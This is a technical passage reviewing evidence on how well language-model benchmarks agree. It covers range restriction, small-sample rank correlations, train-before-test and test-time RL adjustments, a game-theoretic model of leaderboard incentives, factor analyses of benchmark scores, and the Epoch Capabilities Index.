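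The formula is better for judging how much range restriction could lower a correlation than for correcting a low published correlation among frontier models. Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, explain that the correction works when the relation between the two scores is linear with equal scatter throughout, and selection depends on the first score alone. Benchmarks often break the first condition because scores bunch together near 100%. Analysts often break the second by choosing models for their fame or release date. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* calls selection on a third variable indirect range restriction, which is a separate case from Thorndike's Case 2.

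### A correlation that changes sign

Under these conditions, a narrower range can bring a correlation close to zero but can't reverse it. Yet Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found a reversal on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Spearman's rho between MATH and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, was about 0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 in the subset of 188 models with public scores for every subtask.

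Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes in the two groups, but their own controls weaken that explanation. Holding size constant lowers rho to 0.32 in the full population, so size accounts for part of the positive correlation there, but it barely changes rho in the subset, from −0.64 to −0.63. They suggest that selection or training styles may also contribute, since the subset contains a larger share of well-known models. Selection of this kind can create a negative correlation even when the two skills don't conflict. If models become well known by being good at one thing or another, a well-known model that is weak at mathematics is probably strong at something else.

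Other pairs of benchmarks are much less sensitive to the choice of models. For BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, rho stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven groups of models that Sha and Zhao tried, which included single model families and size ranges. An analyst can't tell whether a pair is sensitive without trying several groups.

### What five models can show

Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, tested nine models on dialogue games in 30 languages. To see how the games relate to existing benchmarks, they compared the English results of five models with other published scores:

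| Model | Games, English | GPQA Diamond | HLE | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 39.8 | 82.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 93.6 | 49.8 | 83.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 68.2 | 87.0 | 26.7 | 44.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 91.2 | 40.5 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 90.1 | 37.7 | 83.4 |
| **Tau with the games** | | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

BrowseComp tests how well models find information on the web. Tau was 0.60 with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Hakimov and colleagues note that agreement falls as the tests involve less interactive language use, as they would expect if the games measure something that other benchmarks do not. They also caution that the values are only descriptive with five models.

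This pattern is fragile because it rests on only five models. Reversing one pair changes tau by 0.2, so each step from 0.60 down to 0.00 is a single pair. On HLE, GLM-5.2 leads GPT-5.4 by 0.7 points. If GPT-5.4 had scored one point higher, HLE's tau would be 0.40 instead of 0.20. One more point on GPQA Diamond would raise the tau for that benchmark to 0.60, and slightly more than one point on BrowseComp would raise BrowseComp's to 0.40. Errors of this size are likely, because the published scores come from the models' developers, who used different test procedures, and the game scores come from a single run.

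Even without errors in the scores, unrelated rankings of five models reach a tau of 0.4 or more 24% of the time and 0.6 or more 12% of the time. The chance falls below 5% only at 0.8. With ten models, the minimum that Perlitz and colleagues recommend, unrelated rankings exceed 0.5 about 2% of the time. Ten models are therefore enough to detect a strong relationship but not to measure it precisely.

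Hakimov and colleagues also list GPQA Diamond scores for three weaker models they tested: Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large 3. Including them raises tau between the games and GPQA Diamond from 0.40 to 0.71. Mistral Large 3 has no HLE score, but adding the other two raises tau between the games and HLE from 0.20 to 0.62. The original five models keep the same order, so the increases come from the new pairs. Most of these pairs match a strong model with a weak one, and the games and each benchmark rank nearly all of those the same way.

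*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used even fewer models, calculating correlations between benchmarks and human judgments across four Llama 2 chat models from Meta. Two unrelated rankings of four models have a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly, so some perfect matches are likely to occur by luck when a study compares many pairs of tests. The models also belong to one family and differ mainly in size, so almost any two tests that larger models do better on will appear to agree.

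### Agreement beyond general strength

Comparing a large, varied group of models solves the problem of small samples but makes agreement between benchmarks harder to interpret. Strong models tend to do well on most tests, so two benchmarks can rank models alike without measuring the same skill. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor behind leaderboard scores appears to be a stand-in for model size.

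In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks for the same ability agree more than benchmarks for different abilities. Across 53 models and 56 benchmarks, reasoning tests often correlated as strongly with knowledge tests as tests of the same kind did with each other. In a smaller set covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. The findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024, so they do not depend on mixing old models with new ones. But Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of the models' general strength, so they could not measure how much agreement would remain without it.

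Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, attempted this for translated benchmarks. Developers often test models in smaller languages with a machine translation of MMLU, assuming that it ranks models as a test written in that language would. The study compared translated MMLU with native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages, using 29 models. It first predicted each model's score on the native test from the model's size and its score on Belebele, a reading test in the same language. It then added the translated score:

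$$\text{native score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{size}) + \beta_2\,\text{Belebele} + \beta_3\,\text{translated MMLU}$$

If the translated test reflects only a model's size and command of the language, adding the last term should barely raise *R*², the share of the variation between models that the equation explains.

| Native test | Tau-b with translated MMLU | Gain in *R*² | Evidence of a gain |
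|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 0.128 | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 0.024 | Robust |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 0.076 | Robust |
| Norwegian quiz | 0.85 | 0.041 | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.009 | Marginal |
| Estonian exam questions from a second source | 0.72 | 0.059 | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 0.035 | None |

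Thellmann and colleagues call a result robust if the gain is statistically significant, the interval for β₃ excludes zero, and β₃ stays positive and significant whichever of the 17 model families they leave out. The Danish result lost significance when they left out the Cohere, Llama or Qwen family. Most of the agreement here, a tau-b of 0.82 that would normally count as strong, reflects the models' size and reading ability.

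For the Estonian school exams, model size and Belebele already explained 95.4% of the variation. The translated test added only 2.4 points, but that is about half of what remained. It added more for the test of facts about Sweden, but with 29 models that gain is indistinguishable from chance (*p* = 0.24). The Sweden test is also the only one with open-ended answers, so its weak result could come from its format as well as its local content.

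Model size and a reading test are imperfect controls for general strength. MMLU also measures general strength, so the translated score may simply capture what those controls missed. Thellmann and colleagues partly address this by adding each model's English MMLU score as a third control. Six of the seven gains remained significant, with facts about Sweden again the exception, so familiarity with MMLU's content is unlikely to explain the results on its own. However, all the gains were measured on the same 29 models used to fit the equations, so they don't show how well a translated score would predict a new model's results.

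### What an agreement report should state

Readers can't interpret an agreement figure without knowing which models it covers, how the analyst chose them, and how widely their scores are spread on each benchmark. A report should also state how many independent model families are included and how well each benchmark agrees with itself when repeated.

A developer who offers a benchmark for choosing among frontier models needs to report agreement among those models, as well as across the whole range. If people will use the benchmark to compare models in a single subject, the developer also needs to report agreement by subject. *YourBench* (2025) generated new versions of seven MMLU subjects and tested eight models on them. The models' average scores put them in the same order as on the original questions, but across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation between old and new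 scores was only 0.38. These results support using the new questions to rank models overall, but not to compare them in a single subject.

Ranking the models by size or release date gives a simple baseline for judging a new benchmark's agreement with the reference. If the baseline agrees equally well, the benchmark's agreement is no evidence that it measures a particular skill.

Finally, anyone reporting agreement should say whether the developers used any of the compared models to build the benchmark. Questions chosen because they reproduce a known ranking will reproduce it for the same models. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests whether language models can build efficient benchmarks, therefore reports agreement separately for pairs in which both models were available during construction and pairs in which at least one was held back until the end.

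## Do rankings disagree because models were prepared differently?

Two benchmarks may also rank models differently because developers prepared the models differently. Training data full of multiple-choice questions helps a model on every multiple-choice test, and data full of worked arithmetic helps it on GSM8K. If each developer chooses a different mixture, different models will score best on different benchmarks, even when none is better overall.

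*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as using any knowledge about the tests to decide how to train a model. A developer might add questions and answers to the training data, rewrite web text to resemble them, or try several mixtures of data and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. Unlike contamination, this doesn't involve training on the test's own questions or answers, and it doesn't break the rules of benchmarking. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, but the organisers didn't ban the practice, and it became normal.

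### Older and newer models after the same training

Their remedy is to give every model the same training for the task before testing it. They tried this on 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no later training as assistants. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided them at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind, and fitted the equation

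$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N + r$$

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in its original training, *c* is the level below which models only guess, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones with the same *C*.

The common training for MMLU consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. For GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics examples.

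| Test | Gap between newer and older models, as released | Gap after common training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge, rewritten as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, rewritten as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the gaps after training is statistically significant. The last two rows come from an experiment that checked whether newer models had memorised test questions. In their usual form, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) don't list the answer options for the model. The evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in that form, but they led by more than 11 points when the same questions came with lettered options. Removing the options from MMLU cut the newer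 models' lead there to less than one point. Memorised answers would probably have helped in either form, so the lead on MMLU seems to come mostly from skill at multiple-choice questions.

A controlled experiment shows that the adjustment can nearly cancel an advantage known to come from task training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of older models on the task data, which put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 ahead on GSM8K. Training both groups further on the same data reduced each gap to 0.6 points.

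Common training also changed comparisons between developers. As released, Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 and Pythia models trained with similar computing power. Afterward, all three families followed nearly the same trend.

### Train-before-test on 24 benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also wrote that study, turned the adjustment into a general method called train-before-test and measured its effect on rankings. They used 61 models from six families, the largest with about 14 billion parameters.

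Their benchmarks had to come with at least 1,000 training examples, which left 37 candidates. They dropped seven that require models to write out answers, mainly because of the cost. They dropped another five because training failed to improve more than a fifth of the models, and one because its ranking of untrained models disagreed with nearly all the others. Most of the remaining 24 are multiple-choice tests.

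Zhang and colleagues then trained each model on each benchmark's training examples, going through them five times. To save memory, they trained only a small set of added weights. They repeated this at three learning rates, which control how much each example changes the model, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of validation questions. They then ran the test questions on that version. With 61 models and 24 benchmarks, this produced 1,464 trained models. For comparison, they also ran every test on the models as released (direct evaluation).

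| Rankings compared | Tau, direct evaluation | Tau, train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs of benchmarks, average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K and MathQA | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Pairs of language-understanding tests, average | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| NQ-Open and each other benchmark, average | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity and each benchmark, average | 0.48 | 0.74 |

On average, two benchmarks disagreed on roughly 440 of the 1,830 pairs of models under direct evaluation and about 220 after common training. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It fell between SIQA, the test about social situations, and two others: CommonsenseQA (tau fell from 0.72 to 0.59) and MathQA (from 0.74 to 0.67).

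GSM8K and MathQA are the only two mathematics benchmarks in the study, so the rise to 0.84 is based on a single pair. GSM8K requires a written solution and MathQA is multiple choice, so some of their initial disagreement may come from format rather than mathematics.

Format may also explain the results on NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without giving answer options. In a version of the ranking that ignores statistically insignificant differences, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th of 61 as released, one place below a GPT-2 model with 335 million parameters. After all the models received the same training, it ranked 14th. Its low rank before this training may reflect how it phrased its answers, but the training used up to 50,000 examples per benchmark and could also have taught it some facts.

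Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Zhang and colleagues computed it on text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in their original training. They left out the Gemma models because the software measured their perplexity incorrectly. Giving all the models the same training brought the perplexity rankings much closer to the benchmark rankings. Among base models, even perplexity measured before this shared training predicted the benchmark rankings after it, with an average tau of 0.78. For models that already had instruction training, tau was only 0.51, partly because instruction training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

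Scores on different benchmarks also became more correlated. The first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most between models, accounted for 70% of the variance under direct evaluation and 86% after common training. A model's score on this component rises with the computing power used to train it.

Measurement error explains little of the improvement in agreement. When Zhang and colleagues treated statistically insignificant differences as ties, tau-b still rose from 0.58 to 0.77. On the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions, tau rose from 0.51 to 0.80. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, without any training, also raised average agreement from 0.52 to 0.61, more than a third of the full gain.

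### Models of similar size

The largest models in the study have about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Common training may therefore increase agreement mainly by making it easier to tell large models from small ones. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing models of similar size:

| Parameters | Tau, direct evaluation | Tau, train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
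| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Agreement improved in every size group but stayed far below 0.76 among the larger models. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was only 0.28 even after common training, meaning that two benchmarks ranked 64% of model pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. Zhang and colleagues expected lower values within size groups because a model's potential depends on the computing power used to train it, and grouping by size removes most of that variation, which is another case of restriction of range. But people often choose between models of similar size because their hardware limits what they can run, and for them 0.28 is a better guide than 0.76 to how well benchmarks agree.

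Results within single families also cast doubt on unequal preparation as the explanation. For the Pythia models, tau rose from 0.25 to 0.88 after common training, the largest gain of any family. All eight had learned from the same amount of the same text, so unequal preparation can't explain why their rankings disagreed at first. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Pythia models did no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K. This floor effect hid the models' difference in size until common training removed it. Some of the gain across all 61 models probably has the same cause.

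The Yi models showed almost no gain, from 0.25 to 0.30. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the models are similar in size and in the computing power used to train them.

### Does common training hide real differences?

Giving all models the same training removes a confound if one led only because it knew the test's format, but it hides a real difference if that model led because of a skill the others then learned. On MMLU, the evidence favours the first explanation, because newer models lost their lead when the answer options were removed, without any extra training. There is no similar check for GSM8K. Training on six hundred thousand mathematics examples can teach mathematics as well as format, so older models may have caught up by learning what the newer ones already knew. If so, the 19-point gap was a real difference between the models as released, and someone who wanted to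 use a model straight away would have been right to prefer the newer one.

Higher agreement between benchmarks can't settle the matter either, because benchmarks that reflected only a model's size would also agree perfectly. Giving all the models the same training could also create agreement artificially, if some models respond better to that training on every benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues answer the last point with the perplexity result. They argue that because perplexity measured before this training predicted the rankings after it, the order must reflect something already present in the base models. This is good evidence that the training didn't create the ranking, but weaker evidence about what the ranking measures, since perplexity also improves with size and computing power.

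They also give three answers to the objection that users should simply pick a benchmark close to their own task: benchmarks for the same skill contradict one another under direct evaluation, no benchmark matches an application exactly, and users often adapt models before deploying them. The third answer doesn't apply to the many people who use a commercial model without adapting it. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026), a blog post about the study, Zhang writes that direct evaluation identifies the model that works best immediately, while train-before-test identifies the one that will probably adapt best to new data. A model can therefore rank low as released and high after training, and both ranks can be correct.

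Zhang and colleagues made their recommendation more cautious between versions of the paper. In the abstract of an earlier version, they proposed making train-before-test a default part of benchmarking. In the abstract of the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they present it as a complement to direct evaluation, although they still recommend using both as standard in the conclusion.

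The method is also hard to apply to many newer benchmarks, including AIME, because they come without training data, and to models from companies that don't let outsiders train them easily. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies for the second problem and hope the method will encourage them to change. They accept that training adds to the cost of each benchmark but argue that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks if one ranking predicted the rest. None of their models is close in size to today's leading systems, and none is a reasoning model of the kind that now tops mathematics leaderboards. It is unknown whether common training would make the rankings of those models agree more closely.

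### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) developed a version that needs almost no labelled data. They were also concerned that results depend on the choice of training data. When they trained one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points.

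Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It has two stages:

1. The model repeatedly attempts a single question with a known answer and receives a reward when it is right. This teaches it the format.
2. The model answers the benchmark's own questions 32 times each, without access to the correct answers. The most common answer to each question counts as correct, and the model receives a reward for agreeing with it.

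The second stage works if a model's most frequent answer is usually right. On a medical benchmark, skipping the first stage made one model diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because answering the same thing every time guarantees a majority. The method also doesn't suit programming tasks, where agreement between answers is a poor sign of correctness.

Wang and Heckel, a separate team, applied it to open models from several families, using a different kind of training. They also found a large increase in agreement between GSM8K and MathQA, with the rank correlation (ρ, not tau) rising from 0.58 to 0.91. Rankings on GSM8K and a modified version of it already agreed closely before the training, and they still did afterward.

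Training on test questions raises the concern of contamination, even without the answers, so Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting. They trained models on half of MATH-500 and found almost the same accuracy on the other half. Changing the single labelled question moved the benchmark score by less than one point. For one small model on GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while ordinary training on a large mathematics collection took 32 times as long.

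Wang and Heckel then compared a base model for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In published results, those versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models received the same reinforcement learning, the lead almost disappeared. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

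The conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. The published scores came from other papers, so differences in test settings may account for some of the 27 points. The base model also received reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, much as several of its rivals had, so it may have caught up by learning the same skill. The experiment can't separate this from learning the format. Even after common training, models that had learned from the answers of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead, so they had learned at least something beyond the format.

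### Why developers prepare for the test

Common training could also change what developers do before they submit a model. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper accepted at the ICML conference, analyse this as a game. The organiser first announces how much common training every model will receive. The developers then decide, all at once, how much extra effort to spend on the benchmark. Developer *i* earns a reward that depends on rank, minus the cost of that effort:

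$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i)$$

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing only their own. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10, each unit of effort costs 1, and the weaker model needs 4 units to overtake the stronger. If neither developer spends anything, the weaker model's developer could gain 6 by overtaking. The other developer would then spend a little to regain the lead, and the two would outbid each other until the weaker model's developer could no longer win at a profit and stopped spending. The leader would then have no reason to spend anything, but if they stopped, overtaking would cost only 4 again. No pair of choices is therefore an equilibrium. If overtaking cost 12 from the start, neither developer would spend anything, and the stronger model would stay ahead.

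The general result follows the same reasoning. In any equilibrium the weakest model comes last, so its developer saves money by making no effort. The developer of the next-weakest model can then keep its place for free, and so on up the list. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody makes any extra effort and the ranking follows the models' underlying quality. It exists exactly when, for every rank *r* below the first,

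$$c(e_r) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r$$

where *e<sub>r</sub>* is the effort that the model in place *r* needs to overtake the one above it. If this fails for even one pair of neighbours, there is no equilibrium. Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks generally have none, but the proof applies only where at least one step up the ranking is worth more than it costs. That is most likely on benchmarks where scores are close together because the questions are too easy or too hard. The proof also covers only definite choices of effort, not strategies that involve chance.

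Common training makes the condition easier to meet, because models that have already had a lot of practice gain little from more. Past a certain amount, no developer can profit by overtaking a neighbour, and the equilibrium with no extra effort exists and is unique. The proof relies on several conditions:

- With equal preparation, a better model always scores higher.
- Extra effort never lowers a score, but each further unit adds less, and scores approach a limit.
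- A weaker model's disadvantage, measured in effort, doesn't shrink as the target score rises.
- Effort becomes no cheaper as a developer does more of it, and its total cost grows without limit.
- Developers know the quality of one another's models, and ties don't favour the weaker model.

Chen and colleagues checked these assumptions about scores against five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Without common training, 18 extra training steps would have been enough to change the ranking. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, changing it would have taken at least 384,668 more. That figure comes from extending fitted curves to more than 100 times the range of the data, so it shows only that overtaking would take far more training. Far fewer common steps might be enough to discourage developers from trying to overtake. Chen and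 colleagues estimate that if moving up one place were worth 1,000 extra steps to a developer, about four common steps would stabilise the order of the hardest pair of models to keep in place.

The game leaves out random error in scores, repeated submissions and uncertainty about competitors, all of which real leaderboards have. It also assumes a fixed scoring rule. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) examines how leaderboards based on people's preferences affect the diversity of models that companies build.

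The first condition in the list matters most for interpreting the result because it defines a better model as one that scores higher after equal preparation. The theorem therefore assumes that giving every model the same training reveals the right order. It shows that such a ranking can be stable when developers compete, but it can't show that a user who needs a model to work as released should prefer that ranking.

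## Does one ability explain the scores, and can benchmarks be merged into one ranking?

If benchmarks rank models in broadly the same order, one number per model might replace a table of scores. Zhang and colleagues found that 24 benchmarks came close to this agreement when the models were given the same training. But most people compare models as released, so whether a single number would serve them depends on how much the scores have in common without that training.

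### Components and factors

Suppose five models take two mathematics tests and a coding test. The last two columns come from a principal component analysis of the first three.

| Model | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 50 | 2.02 | −0.39 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 45 | 1.65 | 0.21 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 30 | −0.76 | 1.19 |
| D | 50 | 20 | 40 | −1.27 | −0.80 |
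| E | 40 | 30 | 35 | −1.65 | −0.21 |

The two mathematics tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and 0.6 with the coding test. The analysis first rescales each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between models when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.54, and the first component has a variance of 2.34, which is 78% of the three tests' total variance of 3.

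The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and it accounts for 15% of the variance. Its weights are 0.38, 0.38 and −0.84, so it contrasts mathematics with coding. Model C stands out on this component because it is average at mathematics and last at coding.

Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from. With one factor, model *i*'s rescaled score on test *j* is

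$$z_{ij} = \ell_j F_i + e_{ij}$$

*F* is what the tests share, the loading ℓ is how strongly a test reflects it, and *e* is everything specific to that test, including random error. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.894, 0.894 and 0.671 reproduce all three correlations in the example. Their squares average 0.68, so the factor accounts for 68% of the variance. The first component accounts for more because it also includes some of what is specific to each test. Kearns notes that component analysis does not separate out distortions from a benchmark's instructions or answer format, whereas factor analysis puts them in *e*.

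The same factor accounts for 100% of the common variance, the variance that the tests share. Published percentages are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method and are percentages of the same total. The perfect fit also isn't evidence of a single ability, because three loadings can nearly always reproduce three positive correlations.

### How large is the first factor?

Early studies agreed more on the existence of a general factor than on the number of other factors. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) describes several of them. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, and a general factor that correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used principal components to make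 predictions, including how well models would do as agents. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon and colleagues, 2025) extracted eight factors from the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many components to keep. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any component with more variance than a single test, together with a threshold for the total variance explained. Parallel analysis is usually stricter. It repeats the calculation on a same-sized table of random numbers and keeps only the components with more variance than their random counterparts.

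More recent data also contain one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component accounts for 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. Those five exclude MMLU-Pro, which would probably have lowered the 90% because its correlation with the programming test HumanEval was just 0.04.

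Zhu analysed the 6 July 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, which tests all models under the same conditions. The leaderboard had complete results on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance in scores, and parallel analysis kept only one factor.

A second factor had little chance of passing that test because the first was so large. The variances of the 12 components add up to 12, and the first accounted for 9.53, leaving 2.47 for the other eleven. To pass, the second component's variance had to exceed 1.57, the variance of its random counterpart, but it was only 0.91. The result is good evidence that the first factor is large, but it does little to rule out smaller ones.

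Zhu also tested whether several factors predict scores better than one number. For each of four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and multi-step tool use, Zhu used the other 11 benchmarks to predict the scores of models left out of the fitting. A plain average of the 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors did better with linear methods, which predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore loses a little information about these models.

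Epoch AI named the second dimension "Claudiness" in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In its analysis, the first component accounts for only about half of the variance, perhaps because the benchmarks include video, games and computer use as well as the usual question sets. The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights were on tests of agents doing office and computer tasks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). The weights were negative for VideoMME, a test of understanding video (−0.35), and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models with the highest values on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

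Epoch had to fill many gaps in the table with estimates from the five most similar models, which can exaggerate patterns already present. But its later comparisons suggest the same pattern. Epoch AI's page on Alexander Barry, who leads this work, includes a May 2026 finding that Claude models do better on software engineering, and worse on mathematics, than their overall level predicts. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

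### Why one factor need not mean one mechanism

Factor analysis describes differences between models and contains no information about how any of them works. Imagine 12 skills so separate that work on one never improves another. Developers with larger budgets spend more on all 12. If budget accounts for 80% of the variance in each skill and the rest is independent, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8. The first component then accounts for

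$$\frac{1 + 11 \times 0.8}{12} = 82\%$$

of the variance, slightly more than Zhu found on the real leaderboard.

Release date could play the same role as budget in this example. In Zhu's data, it accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. When Zhu extracted three factors, removing the release-date trend from every benchmark lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop includes zero, so its size is very uncertain. Later models also have newer data and better training methods, so removing the trend removes that real progress as well.

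Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

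A stronger test would use an unusual task that no developer had trained for and check whether the general factor predicted the results. Outsiders can't easily run this test because they don't know what is in the training data. The answer matters to anyone who relies on an overall ranking for a new kind of work, because if the general factor depends on what developers train for, a model could rank first on every familiar test and poorly on a task its developer had ignored. *From Benchmarks to Skills* describes its analogy with human ability tests as mathematical, not cognitive.

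### One scale for models that took different tests

A single number can still be a useful summary, even if many separate abilities lie behind it. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item, so a score of 50% again means that capability equals difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability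 is close to its difficulty, and worse at separating models far from it.

Two models that took different benchmarks can be compared if a third model took both. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and the third model scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Its capability must be 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the difficulties are 20 points apart. If model A took only the easy benchmark and model B took only the hard one, and both scored 50%, B is 20 points more capable than A.

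The connecting model can also distort the comparison. If its developer had trained it heavily for the hard benchmark and it scored 50% there, the hard benchmark would appear only 10 points harder than the easy one. B's lead over A would shrink from 20 points to 10, even though neither model's scores had changed. Real data usually contain many connecting models, which reduces the effect of any one of them.

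*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The 1,324 available scores fill about a fifth of the table. The paper fitted *C*, *D* and α by minimizing the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. The data alone can't fix the scale, because predicted scores stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch now sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

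Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch rescales the scores so that random guessing scores 0, and corrects for known faulty questions, as on FrontierMath. If a model was tested at several settings, Epoch uses its best result on each benchmark. The index therefore reflects a model's best performance, which may cost far more to get than its ordinary performance.

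In November 2026, Epoch switched to a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. The fit starts by treating all capabilities within a wide range as equally likely. It also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and models scores as less noisy near 0% and 100%. If a benchmark's scores typically miss by 10 points when the expected score is 50%, they typically miss by 6 points when it is 90%. The published ECI is the average of a model's plausible capability values, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The two reference models have no interval because Epoch fixed their values, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

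Models with similar scores are often hard to rank. In Epoch AI's frontier trend data, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has an ECI of 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. This overlaps the intervals of OpenAI's o1 (140.9 to 143.7) and o3 (145.3 to 148.5), which don't overlap each other.

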